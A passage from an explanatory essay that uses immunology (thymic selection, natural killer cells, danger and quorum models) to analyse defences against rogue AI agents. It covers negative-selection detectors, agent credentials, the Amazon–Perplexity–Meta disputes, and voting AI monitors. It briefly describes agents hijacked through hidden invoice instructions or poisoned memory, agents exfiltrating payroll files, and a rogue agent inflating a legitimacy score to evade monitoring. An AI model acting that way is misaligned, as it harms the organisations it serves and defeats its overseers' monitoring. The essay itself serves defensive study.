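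| | 64 self strings | 128 self strings |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates, approximate formula | about 1,270 | about 35,800 |
| Candidates, exact P and 46 detectors | 1,243 | 33,561 |
| Candidates, average in the experiment | 1,253 | 34,915 |
| Random changes missed in the experiment | 12.4% | 15.7% |

The theory predicts the amount of computation well. The miss rates are somewhat higher than the 9.4% it predicts for 46 detectors, and they tend to rise with file size.

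The file in the right-hand column is only 512 bytes long. Doubling it again to one kilobyte would raise the number of candidates to about 25 million, because the survival probability shrinks exponentially with file size. Forrest and colleagues recommend avoiding this by making the matching rule stricter as the file grows, so that P stays near 1/s. This requires only about 6.3 times as many candidates as self strings, or roughly 800 for 128 strings, but the program then needs about 295 detectors instead of 46, because each one matches fewer strings.

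The researchers tested the algorithm on a DOS program of 655 strings infected with a real virus, TIMID. The infection altered or added about 76 strings, which made it much easier to detect than a single changed string. The algorithm caught the infection in all 100 trials with ten detectors and in 73% of trials with two.

The paper also proposes giving every computer its own random detectors. If each computer independently has a 10% chance of missing a virus, the chance that ten computers all miss it is one in 10 billion.

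### Patterns that no detector can reach

Some harmful patterns resemble the self so closely that deletion removes every detector that could find them. For example, suppose the self consists of the three-bit strings 011 and 110, and r is 2. A detector for the foreign string 010 must either begin with 01 or end with 10. Every detector that begins with 01 also matches 011, and every detector that ends with 10 also matches 110. Training therefore discards them all, which leaves 010 as a hole that generating more candidates cannot fill.

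The same thing can happen with the actions of AI agents. Suppose one legitimate agent regularly reads customer records, compresses them, and stores them in a backup. Another reads public brochures, compresses them, and sends them to an outside partner. A rogue agent reads customer records, compresses them, and sends them outside. Each pair of consecutive steps is normal, so a defence that has deleted every detector for a normal pair can't detect the theft. A detector that covers all three steps could catch it, but there are more possible three-step patterns than pairs, so the defence would need more detectors and a larger sample of normal behaviour.

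Forrest and colleagues recognised that a virus made entirely of strings already in the protected program, but in a different order, would escape detection. They thought such a virus would be very difficult to write, and suggested cutting the file into strings of a different length on each computer so that the same virus would be unlikely to escape detection on all of them. They compared this to how people differ in their MHC molecules, so that a virus whose fragments escape display in one person may not escape in another.

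Filling the holes would require keeping some detectors that match the self, as the body does. The self-reactive cells that survive in Yu and colleagues' study do little harm in most people because they are hard to activate. Detectors in the 1994 algorithm are not hard to activate, so keeping a self-reactive one would produce false alarms immediately.

### The cost on real network traffic

In *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System* (2001), Kim and Bentley tried the algorithm on 15 to 20 minutes of recorded network traffic. They described each connection by 33 measurements, such as its duration and number of packets. They concentrated on outgoing connections to the port used for email, for which they had 192 normal examples. They used 154 of these to delete detectors that matched normal traffic and kept the other 38 to test for false alarms.

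With r set to 4, the formulas predicted that more than half the candidates would survive, but the program ran for a day without finding a valid detector. The formulas assume random strings, and real traffic is far from random. Kim and Bentley raised r to 9, which made each detector specific enough that about one candidate in three survived. Each detector still took about 70 seconds to produce on their computer.

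With 1,000 detectors, the system flagged between 14% and 16% of the connections in recordings made during four simulated attacks, and 12.6% of the normal connections it had not seen before. Kim and Bentley concluded that the detectors had completely failed to distinguish attack connections from normal ones. The attack recordings presumably included some normal connections as well, which would make the two rates more alike. Increasing the number of detectors from 100 to 1,000 raised the share of connections flagged in the attack recordings by 4 to 5 percentage points, and the false-alarm rate by nearly 5.

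None of these detectors matched any of the 154 training examples. They matched the held-back examples because the 154 connections did not cover all normal email traffic. Deletion guarantees only that the remaining detectors do not match the samples used in it, and each additional detector is another chance to match a part of the self that those samples left out.

Kim and Bentley estimated that catching 80% of intrusions would take 643,775,165 detectors and about 1,429 years of computing. This estimate is doubtful, because putting their reported settings into the formula gives about 71 million detectors and 160 years. The formula also predicts that 1,000 detectors would catch about 1 random string in 44,000, but the detectors caught 1 in 44. Using ten times as many detectors brought only a small gain, which is better evidence that the method was impractical for this traffic.

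Other researchers had reported good results on networks. Hofmeyr and Forrest defined the self more narrowly, as the normal combinations of source, destination and port, and Hofmeyr found ways to cut the number of candidate detectors by up to a factor of a thousand. Kim and Bentley replied that so narrow a definition would miss an intrusion inside an otherwise normal connection. A simple description of the self makes deletion feasible but makes more attacks look normal.

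A simpler way to use the same samples is to store the normal strings themselves and raise an alarm at anything else. For the 512-byte file, a program would store 128 strings, generate no candidates, and catch every string that was not in the original. Forrest and colleagues knew that ordinary checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents, already detected changes. They claimed other advantages for their method, such as dividing the checking among many computers and making it hard for an attacker to alter a file and its detectors together. Those are reasons to use negative selection to protect fixed files across many machines, but not reasons to expect it to be better at learning what normal behaviour looks like.

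In their follow-up, *Towards an Artificial Immune System for Network Intrusion Detection*, Kim and Bentley gave negative selection a smaller role. Detectors evolve by mutation and recombination towards known examples of the non-self, and negative selection discards any offspring that match the self. Kim and Bentley report good detection with few attacks on the self, but they tested the method on three general machine-learning data sets, not on network traffic. The change also gives up much of the method's original appeal, which was that it needed no examples of attacks.

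### When normal behaviour changes

Forrest and colleagues note that their method suits strings that are "fairly stable". Suppose the owner of the 128-string file installs an update that replaces one string with a new, effectively random one. The detectors would flag the update about 84% of the time, as often as they would flag a virus that made the same change. The same is true of any change made after training, so the detection rate for a given change is also the false-alarm rate when that change is legitimate.

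Giving each computer different detectors makes this worse. If ten computers each have a 90% chance of noticing a virus, at least one will almost certainly catch it. But if the owner installs a legitimate update on all ten, at least one will almost certainly raise a false alarm, and probably about nine will.

A file's owner can fix this by generating new detectors after every update, because the owner knows when the update happened and can check where it came from. Retraining is harder when the self is behaviour, because normal behaviour changes gradually and nobody announces it. A defence that retrains rarely will attack new legitimate habits, but one that retrains constantly may include a rogue agent's actions in its sample of the self and then delete the detectors that would have caught the agent. Forrest and colleagues state that the method requires the protected data to be uncorrupted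 when the program generates its detectors.

### The Thymus Simulator

The *Agent-Native Immune System* that Shen and colleagues proposed in 2026 would test its defences in a component called the Thymus Simulator. When an agent's self-monitoring detects something suspicious, the system generates several candidate defences, called vaccines. A vaccine might be a rule that forbids certain uses of a tool, or a small adjustment to the model's internal workings. The Thymus Simulator generates a collection of benign agent behaviours, which grows as the agent works, and runs each vaccine on them.

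The test measures a candidate's Autoimmunity Rate:

Autoimmunity Rate = benign actions that the candidate blocks / all benign actions in the collection

The system rejects a candidate whose rate is above a tolerance τ, which Shen and colleagues put at "typically 0.01–0.05". A candidate must also keep the agent's reasoning roughly as consistent with its goal as it was before. The system deploys the candidates that pass and distributes them to other agents.

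This is a more forgiving version of negative selection than the 1994 algorithm, which discarded a detector after a single match. Some tolerance is sensible, since a defence that never blocks anything resembling normal behaviour will miss attacks that look similar. But 1% to 5% is a lot. A vaccine just within that tolerance would block 10,000 to 50,000 of every million benign actions. If a task takes 20 actions and blocks are independent, a 1% rate would interrupt about 18% of legitimate tasks, and a 5% rate about 64%. In practice the blocks would probably cluster in certain tasks, so fewer tasks would be interrupted, but some of those would be impossible to finish.

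The formula also leaves out some harm because it counts only blocked actions. Shen and colleagues allow a vaccine to pass, block, quarantine or raise an alert about what it examines, so a vaccine that quarantined every benign action would have an Autoimmunity Rate of zero, though the check on the agent's reasoning might catch it. The limit has to apply to all vaccines together, because ten that each block a different 1% of benign actions would block 10% in total. Shen and colleagues do require this when several adjustments to a model's weights are combined.

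Sharing vaccines between agents is also risky, because a vaccine tested on an accounting agent's history may block the ordinary work of an agent that writes software. In the proposed protocol, the receiving agent checks where a vaccine came from before loading it, and the system later audits how well it works. Testing the vaccine first on the receiving agent's own benign actions would be safer.

Shen and colleagues describe their paper as a conceptual framework and say they have not yet run large-scale experiments measuring the Autoimmunity Rate, so the rates that a working Thymus Simulator would achieve are unknown. The designers chose the limit τ, which could be much stricter. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that methods for choosing it are underdeveloped.

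### Why new work is the hardest part of the self to sample

If a vaccine blocks none of 300 randomly chosen benign actions, a tester can be about 95% confident that it blocks fewer than 1% of all such actions. Axelsson's hypothetical network needed a rate below 1 in 100,000 for most of its alarms to be real, and showing that takes about 300,000 benign actions without a block. An operator with many agents could collect that many in a day.

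The calculation assumes that future actions will resemble the ones in the test, which is often false for legitimate agents. People use general-purpose agents partly because they can give them jobs that no agent has done before. Suppose 1% of an agent's future benign actions belong to kinds of work missing from the collection, and a vaccine blocks half of those and nothing else. Its measured Autoimmunity Rate would be zero, but in use it would block 5,000 of every million benign actions.

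The DNA in thymus cells already encodes nearly every protein the body will ever make, and AIRE lets those cells display proteins from tissues that young T cells have never been in. An operator has no comparable list of everything legitimate agents will do. The Thymus Simulator could generate plausible new tasks, but the quality of its collection would still depend on how well it predicted what people will ask for.

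An operator that knows about new work in advance can do better by running the job in a test environment first. It could add the agent's actions to the collection and discard the defences that block them before the real work begins. This is probably the closest equivalent to AIRE, and it would suit planned changes such as a new model or a new tool. It is especially important when the model changes, because every agent that uses the model may start behaving differently on the same day, and a defence trained on the old behaviour could stop many of them at once.

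Emergencies are harder to rehearse. An agent that restores a company's files after a disaster may copy huge amounts of data, use credentials that have been idle for months, and overwrite thousands of files within minutes. Years of ordinary work might contain no example of this, so the defence would be most likely to stop the agent during a disaster, when the company needs it most.

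## How a defence could tell a legitimate agent from a rogue one

Suppose an accounting agent emails a company's payroll file to an outside address. The agent is legitimate if the finance director told it to send the file to the auditors, and rogue if it followed an instruction that an attacker hid in an invoice. In both cases it may run the same model, use the same email tool and hold the same valid password. Only its authority differs. That authority depends on who asked for what, which a defence can only partly work out from the agent's behaviour.

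Checking an agent's model isn't enough to show that the agent is legitimate, because an attacker can also take control through its memory. Shen and colleagues cite an attack in which three planted memory records took over an agent's choice of tools more than 70% of the time. A defence therefore needs evidence of who sent an agent and what they allowed it to do. Cells carry marks that serve a related purpose, helping the immune system recognise them as part of the body.

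### The marks that cells display

Class I MHC molecules display fragments of a cell's proteins to killer T cells. Many viruses evade these T cells by stopping the infected cell from displaying class I molecules, and many cancers lose the molecules too.

Natural killer cells, which belong to the innate system, help close this gap. In the 1980s the Swedish immunologist Klas Kärre proposed that they attack cells that lack the body's normal markers, an idea known as "missing self". Kärre and his colleagues tested this idea with mouse tumour cells that had lost most of their class I molecules. Mice rejected these cells, but the original tumour, which still had the molecules, grew. Later research explained this result by showing that natural killer cells have inhibitory receptors that bind class I molecules and activating receptors that bind signs of stress or infection. The cells kill when activation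 outweighs inhibition.

Natural killer cells do not always kill a cell that lacks the usual mark, its class I molecules. Red blood cells carry hardly any of these molecules, yet natural killer cells leave them alone, probably because red blood cells also lack the molecules that would activate an attack. A few people inherit a defect that removes most class I molecules from all their cells. Their natural killer cells respond weakly and mostly spare those cells, so a missing mark seems to count for less when healthy cells commonly lack it.

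Marks can also be forged. Human cytomegalovirus, a common herpesvirus, removes class I molecules from the cells it infects and makes a look-alike that binds an inhibitory receptor on some natural killer cells.

### How the body tolerates harmless outsiders

Food and gut bacteria are foreign, so marks of self can't protect them. The body has to learn to leave them alone. Immune cells in the gut wall pick up food proteins and carry them to nearby lymph nodes. If there are no signs of infection, these cells turn some of the helper T cells that recognise the proteins into regulatory T cells, which suppress attacks on the food. Babies who start eating peanut early are much less likely to become allergic to it.

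The body tolerates gut bacteria only in certain places. Mucus and antibodies keep most of them away from the gut wall, and regulatory T cells restrain the immune response to those that come close. If the same bacteria enter the blood, the immune system attacks them, sometimes violently.

A website could similarly let any unfamiliar agent read its public pages at a modest speed and demand proof of authority only when the agent tries to open an account or spend money. A mistake about a harmless visitor would then do little damage, and the site would still protect the places where a rogue agent could do the most harm.

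### Marks for AI agents

The simplest way to mark a legitimate agent is to give it an identifier. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Alan Chan and colleagues (2024) proposed giving one to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and linking it to information that others can look up. This could include who runs the system, which safety tests it has passed, and any past incidents. An identifier lets people complain to the right company, but a rogue agent can copy one, so a defence also needs proof that the identifier belongs to the agent using it.

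Signed web requests can prove to a website which company runs an agent. The company keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. For each request, its software uses the secret key to compute a signature over the website's address and an expiry time, and the website checks the signature with the public key. An eavesdropper can't reuse the signature on another site or after it expires. The signature need not show which customer sent the agent or what that customer allowed it to do.

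OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025, and the web security company Cloudflare checks such signatures for its customers. Large companies can still launch agents that do not sign their requests. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaint that Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, does not identify itself while browsing.

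Authenticated delegation lets a website check what a user has allowed an agent to do. Many websites already use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one app limited access to an account on another without sharing the password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposed extending OAuth with three linked credentials. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third, a delegation token, records what the user has permitted the agent to do. A shop could then accept an agent's grocery order but refuse to let it change the delivery address if the user hadn't permitted that.

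OAuth is widely used, but some prominent shopping agents work without such a token. Amazon says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. According to Constantin, Meta replied that whatever a customer shares is kept in secure storage, where Muse can use it but can't see it. In both versions the agent can log in as the customer, so the shop can't tell from the login which actions the customer meant to allow.

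Hardware attestation shows what software a machine is running. A chip contains a secret key that its owner can't extract. When the machine starts, the chip computes a short code from the software it loads. A remote checker sends a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign the number and the code together. The checker compares the code with that of an approved version. Cloud companies already sell machines with this feature, and Shen and colleagues put attestation at the base of their proposed immune system for agents. An agent misled by a malicious invoice would still pass the test, because its software hasn't changed.

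The software around the model can address that weakness by labelling each piece of text with its source, such as the user, a colleague's agent or an unknown web page. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* compares these labels to MHC molecules and describes a design in which a text's contents cannot raise its level of trust. A line in an invoice that is written as if it came from the finance director would still be labelled as part of an invoice.

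Companies that sell models commonly use a crude form of labelling already, separating the developer's instructions from the user's and from text that tools return, and training their models to weight each differently. But a model may still obey text it should treat only as information. The labels give firm protection only if the surrounding software also blocks sensitive actions that untrusted text could have prompted. This blocking would sometimes stop legitimate work, since people ask agents to read an email and follow the instructions in it.

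| Mark | Legitimate agent without it | Stolen credential | Agent exceeding its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Looks unknown | Works for the thief until its issuer cancels it | Shows whom to contact |
| Signed request | Looks unknown | Works if the thief has the secret key | Not detected |
| Delegation token | Can't use the account | Limits the thief to the token's permissions | Blocks actions outside the written permissions |
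| Hardware attestation | Can't prove what software it runs | Stops use on another machine if the credential is tied to the chip | Not detected if the software is unchanged |
| Label on instructions | Its instructions count as untrusted | Not detected | Blocks some actions prompted by outsiders |

### Agents without credentials

A researcher who uses a free model to run an agent on a laptop may have no company to vouch for the agent. Whether a defence should stop agents without credentials depends on how many legitimate agents lack them.

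In the hypothetical company, 10 of a million agent sessions are rogue, and missing a rogue session does 10,000 times as much harm as wrongly stopping a legitimate one. If all 10 rogue sessions lack credentials, stopping every session without credentials prevents as much harm as 100,000 wrongful stops would cause. The policy is therefore worthwhile only if fewer than 100,000 legitimate sessions, or about 10%, lack credentials. If half the rogue sessions carry valid credentials, the limit falls to 5%. This is one reason to give a missing credential little weight while adoption is low, just as natural killer cells respond weakly to missing class I molecules in people born without them.

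The calculation assumes the company has no other evidence. If it can also see what uncredentialed agents are doing, it could leave most of them alone, as natural killer cells spare red blood cells.

### Stolen credentials and agents that exceed their task

Many access tokens work for anyone who holds them, like cash. Tying a token to a secret key stored in a chip prevents a thief from using it elsewhere, and a short lifetime limits the damage if the thief uses it anyway. Neither measure helps when an attacker controls the running agent through poisoned memory or hidden instructions, because the agent will use the token for the attacker.

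An agent that drifts beyond its task on its own is closer to a cancer. Cancer cells come from the body and often still carry its class I MHC molecules, so natural killer cells may not attack them. Killer T cells can sometimes recognise them anyway, because the molecules display fragments of mutated proteins. These fragments give the immune system a sample of what a cell is making, whereas a credential shows only where an agent came from.

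The closest computing equivalent is a record of the agent's actions, preferably one made by the surrounding software, since a rogue agent could falsify its own. Shen and colleagues propose scoring such a record with a Behavioral Legitimacy Index:

Behavioral Legitimacy Index = total weight of authorised tool calls / total weight of all tool calls

More sensitive calls carry more weight. Suppose an agent makes 990 authorised calls with a weight of 1 and one unauthorised call with a weight of 10. Its score, the authorised share of the total weight, is 990/1,000, or 99%. If it makes 99,990 authorised calls instead, its score rises to 99.99%, even though the unauthorised call is the same. A rogue agent could therefore improve its score by doing a lot of ordinary work, so a defence should examine each unauthorised call separately instead of relying on the score.

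The index also needs a list of what is authorised. A rule such as "may send email" would allow an agent to email the stolen payroll file. The narrower rule "may send payroll files only to the auditors" would prohibit that, but someone has to write it in advance, and people use agents partly to avoid specifying everything.

### Amazon, Perplexity and Meta

An agent can have good credentials, stay within its user's instructions, and still be unwelcome. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Amazon, the companies had agreed in 2024 to a pause on agentic shopping, and Perplexity later restarted it with the assistant disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser (Engadget, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*).

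Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers, and on a similar Californian law. Perplexity replied that its users were the ones accessing Amazon's servers. It also accused Amazon of wanting to keep Comet out because AI agents don't look at advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

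The courts disagreed about whose permission mattered. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. It thought Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put that order on hold and then overturned it on 4 August. It reasoned that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user is the one accessing Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

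That ruling does not establish a general right to send agents into shops. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and a footnote confirms that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December, Eslinger reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) that a federal judge had dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

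Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Besides the complaints about identification and login details, Amazon accuses Muse of scraping account data and showing shoppers products that ignore their history. Meta says that Muse asks users to confirm sensitive actions and that a separate monitoring agent approves whatever Muse sends online, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*.

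Amazon's security concerns are reasonable, since a shop can hardly judge an agent that hides what it is. But Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep rivals' agents out. The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) notes that shopping agents could take customers to other shops and cost Amazon sales and advertising revenue. Amazon argues that outside agents should need a shop's permission first, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Amazon says its own agent for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out. This is a looser rule than the one it wants for others, because brands are included unless they opt out.

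The dispute also shows why agent companies may not mark their agents voluntarily. Amazon prohibits all other companies' shopping agents, so an agent that identified itself honestly would only be easier to block. A healthy cell, by contrast, gains nothing by hiding from its own body. Agent companies would have more reason to sign their requests if websites promised to admit signed agents that behave well.

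### Who decides what counts as self

Inside one company, legitimacy is fairly simple to define because the company decides which agents may work on its systems. The agents it approves are part of the self. On the open web, legitimacy depends on several parties. Customers can authorise an agent to use their accounts, website owners can set terms for their servers, and courts decide who prevails when the two disagree. The company that makes the agent decides what identification it carries.

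Website owners can abuse their power to exclude visitors. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, accepts that owners need to be able to shut out hostile visitors but expects them to claim more control than they need. He also warns that if every site can set binding conditions, people may accidentally break the law on sites whose rules they haven't read.

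Security companies may end up with much of this power, because one company can check visitors for very many websites. If it refuses to recognise the researcher's agent on the laptop, the agent could lose access to all of them at once, even though none of them chose to exclude it.

The measured error rate also depends on who decides which agents are legitimate. Suppose a shop blocks 1,000 agents, of which 10 belong to thieves and 990 are doing harmless shopping for customers. If the shop's policy is to admit no outside agents, it will count all 1,000 blocks as correct, while its customers would count 990 of them as allergic errors.

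## Waiting for a second sign of harm before attacking

An operator who can't be sure which agents are legitimate can still require separate evidence of harm before a defence attacks. T cells follow a similar rule, which helps explain why the self-reactive cells that survive the thymus seldom cause disease. Immunologists disagree about whether the decisive evidence is damage to the body or several immune cells reacting to the same target. Computer scientists have tried versions of both.

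### The two-signal rule

A T cell gets its first signal when its receptor binds a protein fragment on another cell. The second signal, called costimulation, comes mainly from CD80 and CD86, molecules on the immune cells that present fragments to T cells. Both molecules bind CD28, another receptor on the T cell. According to *Co-stimulatory signal deficiency impairs cytotoxic T lymphocyte function in tumor immune evasion*, a T cell needs both signals to make large amounts of interleukin-2 (IL-2), a cytokine that causes T cells to multiply. With only the first signal, it makes little IL-2 and tends to become anergic, meaning it survives but stops responding. *Biomechanics of T Cell Dysfunctions in Chronic Diseases* adds that an anergic cell fails to respond even if it later meets the same target with full costimulation.

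The body makes most of its own proteins all the time, so a self-reactive T cell that leaves the thymus will probably first meet its target in healthy tissue, without costimulation, and become anergic. A T cell that fits a virus usually meets its target only during an infection, when costimulation is available. Requiring costimulation can therefore disable many self-reactive cells while sparing most of the useful ones.

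Jenkins and Schwartz (1987) gave an early demonstration in *Antigen presentation by chemically modified splenocytes induces antigen-specific T cell unresponsiveness*. They used a chemical to attach a pigeon protein to mouse spleen cells and injected the cells into mice. The mice's T cells stopped responding to the protein. Spleen cells from a strain with different MHC molecules did not have this effect, so the T cells had to recognise the protein to become inactive. Immunologists later concluded that the chemical had left the first signal intact and removed the second.

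A single encounter with its target without costimulation may not be enough to make a T cell anergic, or unresponsive. In *Immature and Maturation-Resistant Human Dendritic Cells Generated from Bone Marrow*, T cells that had never met their target stayed responsive after one such encounter in the laboratory and became anergic after two.

### Matzinger's danger model

The two-signal rule doesn't explain what makes a presenting cell supply costimulation. In 1989 the immunologist Charles Janeway proposed that the cell does so when it detects molecules typical of microbes. This would explain why vaccines made from a purified protein often work only with an adjuvant, an added ingredient that in many vaccines came from microbes. But mice also reject transplants from other strains of mice, even though the transplants contain no microbes.

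Polly Matzinger suggested in 1994 that damage triggers the immune response. Cells that die from injury spill their contents, unlike cells that die as part of the body's orderly replacement process. In her danger model, presenting cells called dendritic cells collect proteins from their surroundings. If they also detect signs of injury, they supply costimulation. Otherwise, they make T cells tolerant of those proteins.

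*How tissue injury alarms the immune system* lists several observations that are puzzling if the immune system attacks whatever is foreign. Pregnant women do not reject a fetus, although half its genes come from the father. Breasts start making milk proteins in adulthood, long after the immune system learned what is self. Brushing the teeth often lets bacteria into the blood without causing sepsis. According to the danger model, the immune system tolerates all of these because they do no serious damage. The model also offers an explanation of autoimmune disease. During an infection, a dendritic cell may pick up the body's own healthy proteins along with the microbe's and present both as dangerous. Greensmith, Whitbrook and Aickelin (2010), in *Artificial Immune Systems*, apply this explanation to multiple sclerosis.

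An experiment on mice supports the idea that an attack needs both a matching T cell and a sign of trouble. *Ocular antigen does not cause disease unless presented in the context of inflammation* found that T cells did not attack a protein in the eye unless they met it during inflammation. A virus carrying the same protein caused no eye disease in mice without T cells that recognise it.

The immunologist Peter Bretscher, one of the model's main critics, accepts in *The Activation and Inactivation of Mature CD4 T cells* (2014) that danger signals affect how fast and strongly the immune system responds, but doubts that they decide whether it responds. A danger signal shows that something is wrong nearby but not which protein is responsible, so it should activate self-reactive T cells as readily as useful ones. He thinks the model would predict more autoimmune disease than people have.

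Bretscher also describes an experiment with lysozyme, a protein from hen eggs. About half the helper T cells that respond to it recognise one particular fragment. His group disabled those T cells in some mice and then gave all the mice the same lysozyme injection. The T cells that recognise other fragments responded in the ordinary mice but hardly at all in the treated ones. Any danger in the injection was the same for both groups, so danger alone could not have been enough to make these T cells respond. This is good evidence that T cells help one another, though it doesn't show that they can respond without danger.

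Another difficulty is that "danger" is vague. Greensmith and colleagues point out that nobody has found a single danger signal, and *A Review on Immune-Inspired Node Fault Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* notes that separating danger from non-danger raises the same kind of problem as separating self from non-self.

Bretscher's objection about specificity also applies to defensive AI. Suppose a rogue agent is corrupting a company's files, and the defence uses "the company is under attack" as its second signal. That signal applies equally to every agent in the company, so it would confirm every mistaken suspicion, including one about a backup agent hurriedly copying files to save them. A better second signal would link the harm to a particular agent, for example by showing that files became unreadable just after that agent wrote to them.

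### T cells that act in numbers

Bretscher and Melvin Cohn had proposed a different second signal in 1970. In their model, an immune cell that meets its target becomes active only if another immune cell recognises the same target and helps it. Without that help, it becomes inactive. Self-reactive cells mature one or a few at a time and meet their target immediately, so they rarely find a partner. Cells that recognise a virus can accumulate for years before the virus arrives, so they are more likely to find one.

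Bretscher supports this with experiments from the 1960s by William Weigle, who injected newborn rabbits with large amounts of cow albumin, a blood protein. At three months, the rabbits did not make antibodies against cow albumin. They also did not respond to sheep albumin, which is very similar, but they did respond to human albumin, which is fairly different. Bretscher estimates that the rabbits had perhaps four times as many immune cells able to recognise the human protein as the sheep protein. If a response requires some minimum number of cells, this difference could explain why the rabbits responded only to the human protein.

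Butler, Kardar and Chakraborty (2013), in *Quorum sensing allows T cells to discriminate between self and nonself*, developed a mathematical model of such a minimum, or quorum. Levine (2014), in a commentary on it, shows why the body can't rely on each T cell being right. Suppose the thymus tests a T cell against M of the body's N protein fragments, and p is the chance that a receptor reacts to any one fragment. The chance of a reaction that the thymus failed to prevent is then x = p(1 − M/N) for each pairing of a receptor with a fragment. With T different receptors, the chance that none of them reacts to any self fragment is

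(1 − x)^(TN) ≈ exp(−xTN)

Levine puts T at about a million and the result at about 1 in 10,000. Almost everyone should therefore have T cells that react to their own proteins, which matches what Yu and colleagues found in healthy people's blood.

A quorum can make these errors harmless. Activated T cells release IL-2, and a full response begins only when its concentration reaches a threshold. *Towards a quantitative theory of tolerance* (Mora and Walczak, 2023) reports that the best quorum in its model is about 40 cells. That is more than the 10 to 30 T cells that react to a typical self fragment after deletion in the thymus, but fewer than the 50 to 100 that react to a typical foreign one.

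Later experiments support the general idea. *Quantifying changes in the T cell receptor repertoire during thymic development* cites an estimate that a quorum requires at least 30 activated cells. In the paper's own analysis, a single receptor was not enough to reliably identify which population a T cell came from, but a few dozen receptors together were.

Mora and Walczak also point out that the number of T cells that fit a fragment varies 10- to 100-fold between fragments, even before deletion. If 200 cells fit a self fragment and the thymus deletes half of them, 100 remain, as many as would react to a foreign fragment. A quorum of 40 would then permit an autoimmune attack, so other restraints must also exist.

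### Ten monitors that vote

The mathematics of a quorum also applies to AI monitors, models that watch what an agent does and flag anything suspicious. Suppose a company has ten monitors, each with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent. If each monitor flags a session with probability r, the chance that at least k of them flag it is

P(at least k) = sum over j from k to 10 of C(10, j) × rʲ × (1 − r)¹⁰⁻ʲ

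where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j monitors from ten. Setting r to 0.8 gives the sensitivity of the whole group, and setting it to 0.01 gives its false-positive rate.

| Rule for stopping a session | Rogue sessions caught | Legitimate sessions stopped, per million |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 80% | 10,000 |
| Any one of ten independent monitors | more than 99.99% | about 95,600 |
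| Any three of ten independent monitors | about 99.99% | about 114 |
| Any five of ten independent monitors | about 99.4% | fewer than 1 |
| Any three of ten identical copies | 80% | 10,000 |

Requiring at least three of ten independent monitors to flag a session reduces both false positives and missed attacks. The group's false-positive rate is 0.011%, nearly 90 times lower than that of one monitor. If the monitors are copies of one model that give the same answers to the same input, the group makes the same errors as a single monitor.

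Real monitors will fall somewhere in between. Suppose ten monitors behave like copies in a tenth of cases and independently in the rest. Their combined false-positive rate is then

0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.011% ≈ 0.11%

This is almost ten times the rate for fully independent monitors. The combined sensitivity also falls, to about 98%. A small amount of shared error therefore removes much of the benefit of voting.

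Different AI models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and also between larger, more accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

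Those results come mostly from test questions, and the errors of monitors watching agents could be more alike or less alike than these. An operator can measure this by checking how often its monitors wrongly flag the same legitimate sessions. Ten monitors that share a base model are likely to wrongly flag many of the same sessions, even if each has different instructions. Using models from several companies may help, but giving the monitors different evidence should help more. One could read the agent's messages, another look only at changes to files, and a third compare payments with the company's invoices.

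Requiring several monitors to agree doesn't make up for poor accuracy, even if their errors are completely independent. If each of ten monitors wrongly flags 20% of legitimate sessions, about 32% of those sessions will get at least three flags, so a three-flag rule will wrongly flag more sessions than a single monitor would. Bretscher (2022), in *An integrated view of immunological tolerance*, describes a similar limit in the body. If the thymus did not first remove most self-reactive cells, so many would emerge at once that they would activate one another.

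### Hofmeyr and Forrest's network system

In *Immunity by Design*, Hofmeyr and Forrest describe a 1990s security system that protected 50 computers at the University of New Mexico. It used both a threshold on repeated matches and a second signal from a person. Each computer had 100 random detectors, and negative selection had removed those that matched normal connections. The count of matches slowly fell back to zero, so a detector raised an alarm only after it had matched more than ten times within a limited period.

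A threshold like this can miss an attack from many machines, because each detector may match only once or twice. Each time a detector on a computer made its first match, the system therefore lowered that computer's threshold by one, then gradually raised it again. Hofmeyr and Forrest compared this to inflammation, which makes nearby immune cells easier to activate.

After an alarm, the system waited a day for a person to confirm by email that the connection was abnormal. If no email came, it treated the alarm as false and destroyed the detector that had raised it. Confirmed detectors could become long-lived memory detectors, which needed only a single match to raise an alarm. In a simulation, the system detected 23% of the connections in an attack the first time and 76% when the same attack returned three months later.

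Hofmeyr and Forrest tested the design on 50 days of recorded traffic. They trained it on the first 43 days and counted false alarms over the last seven.

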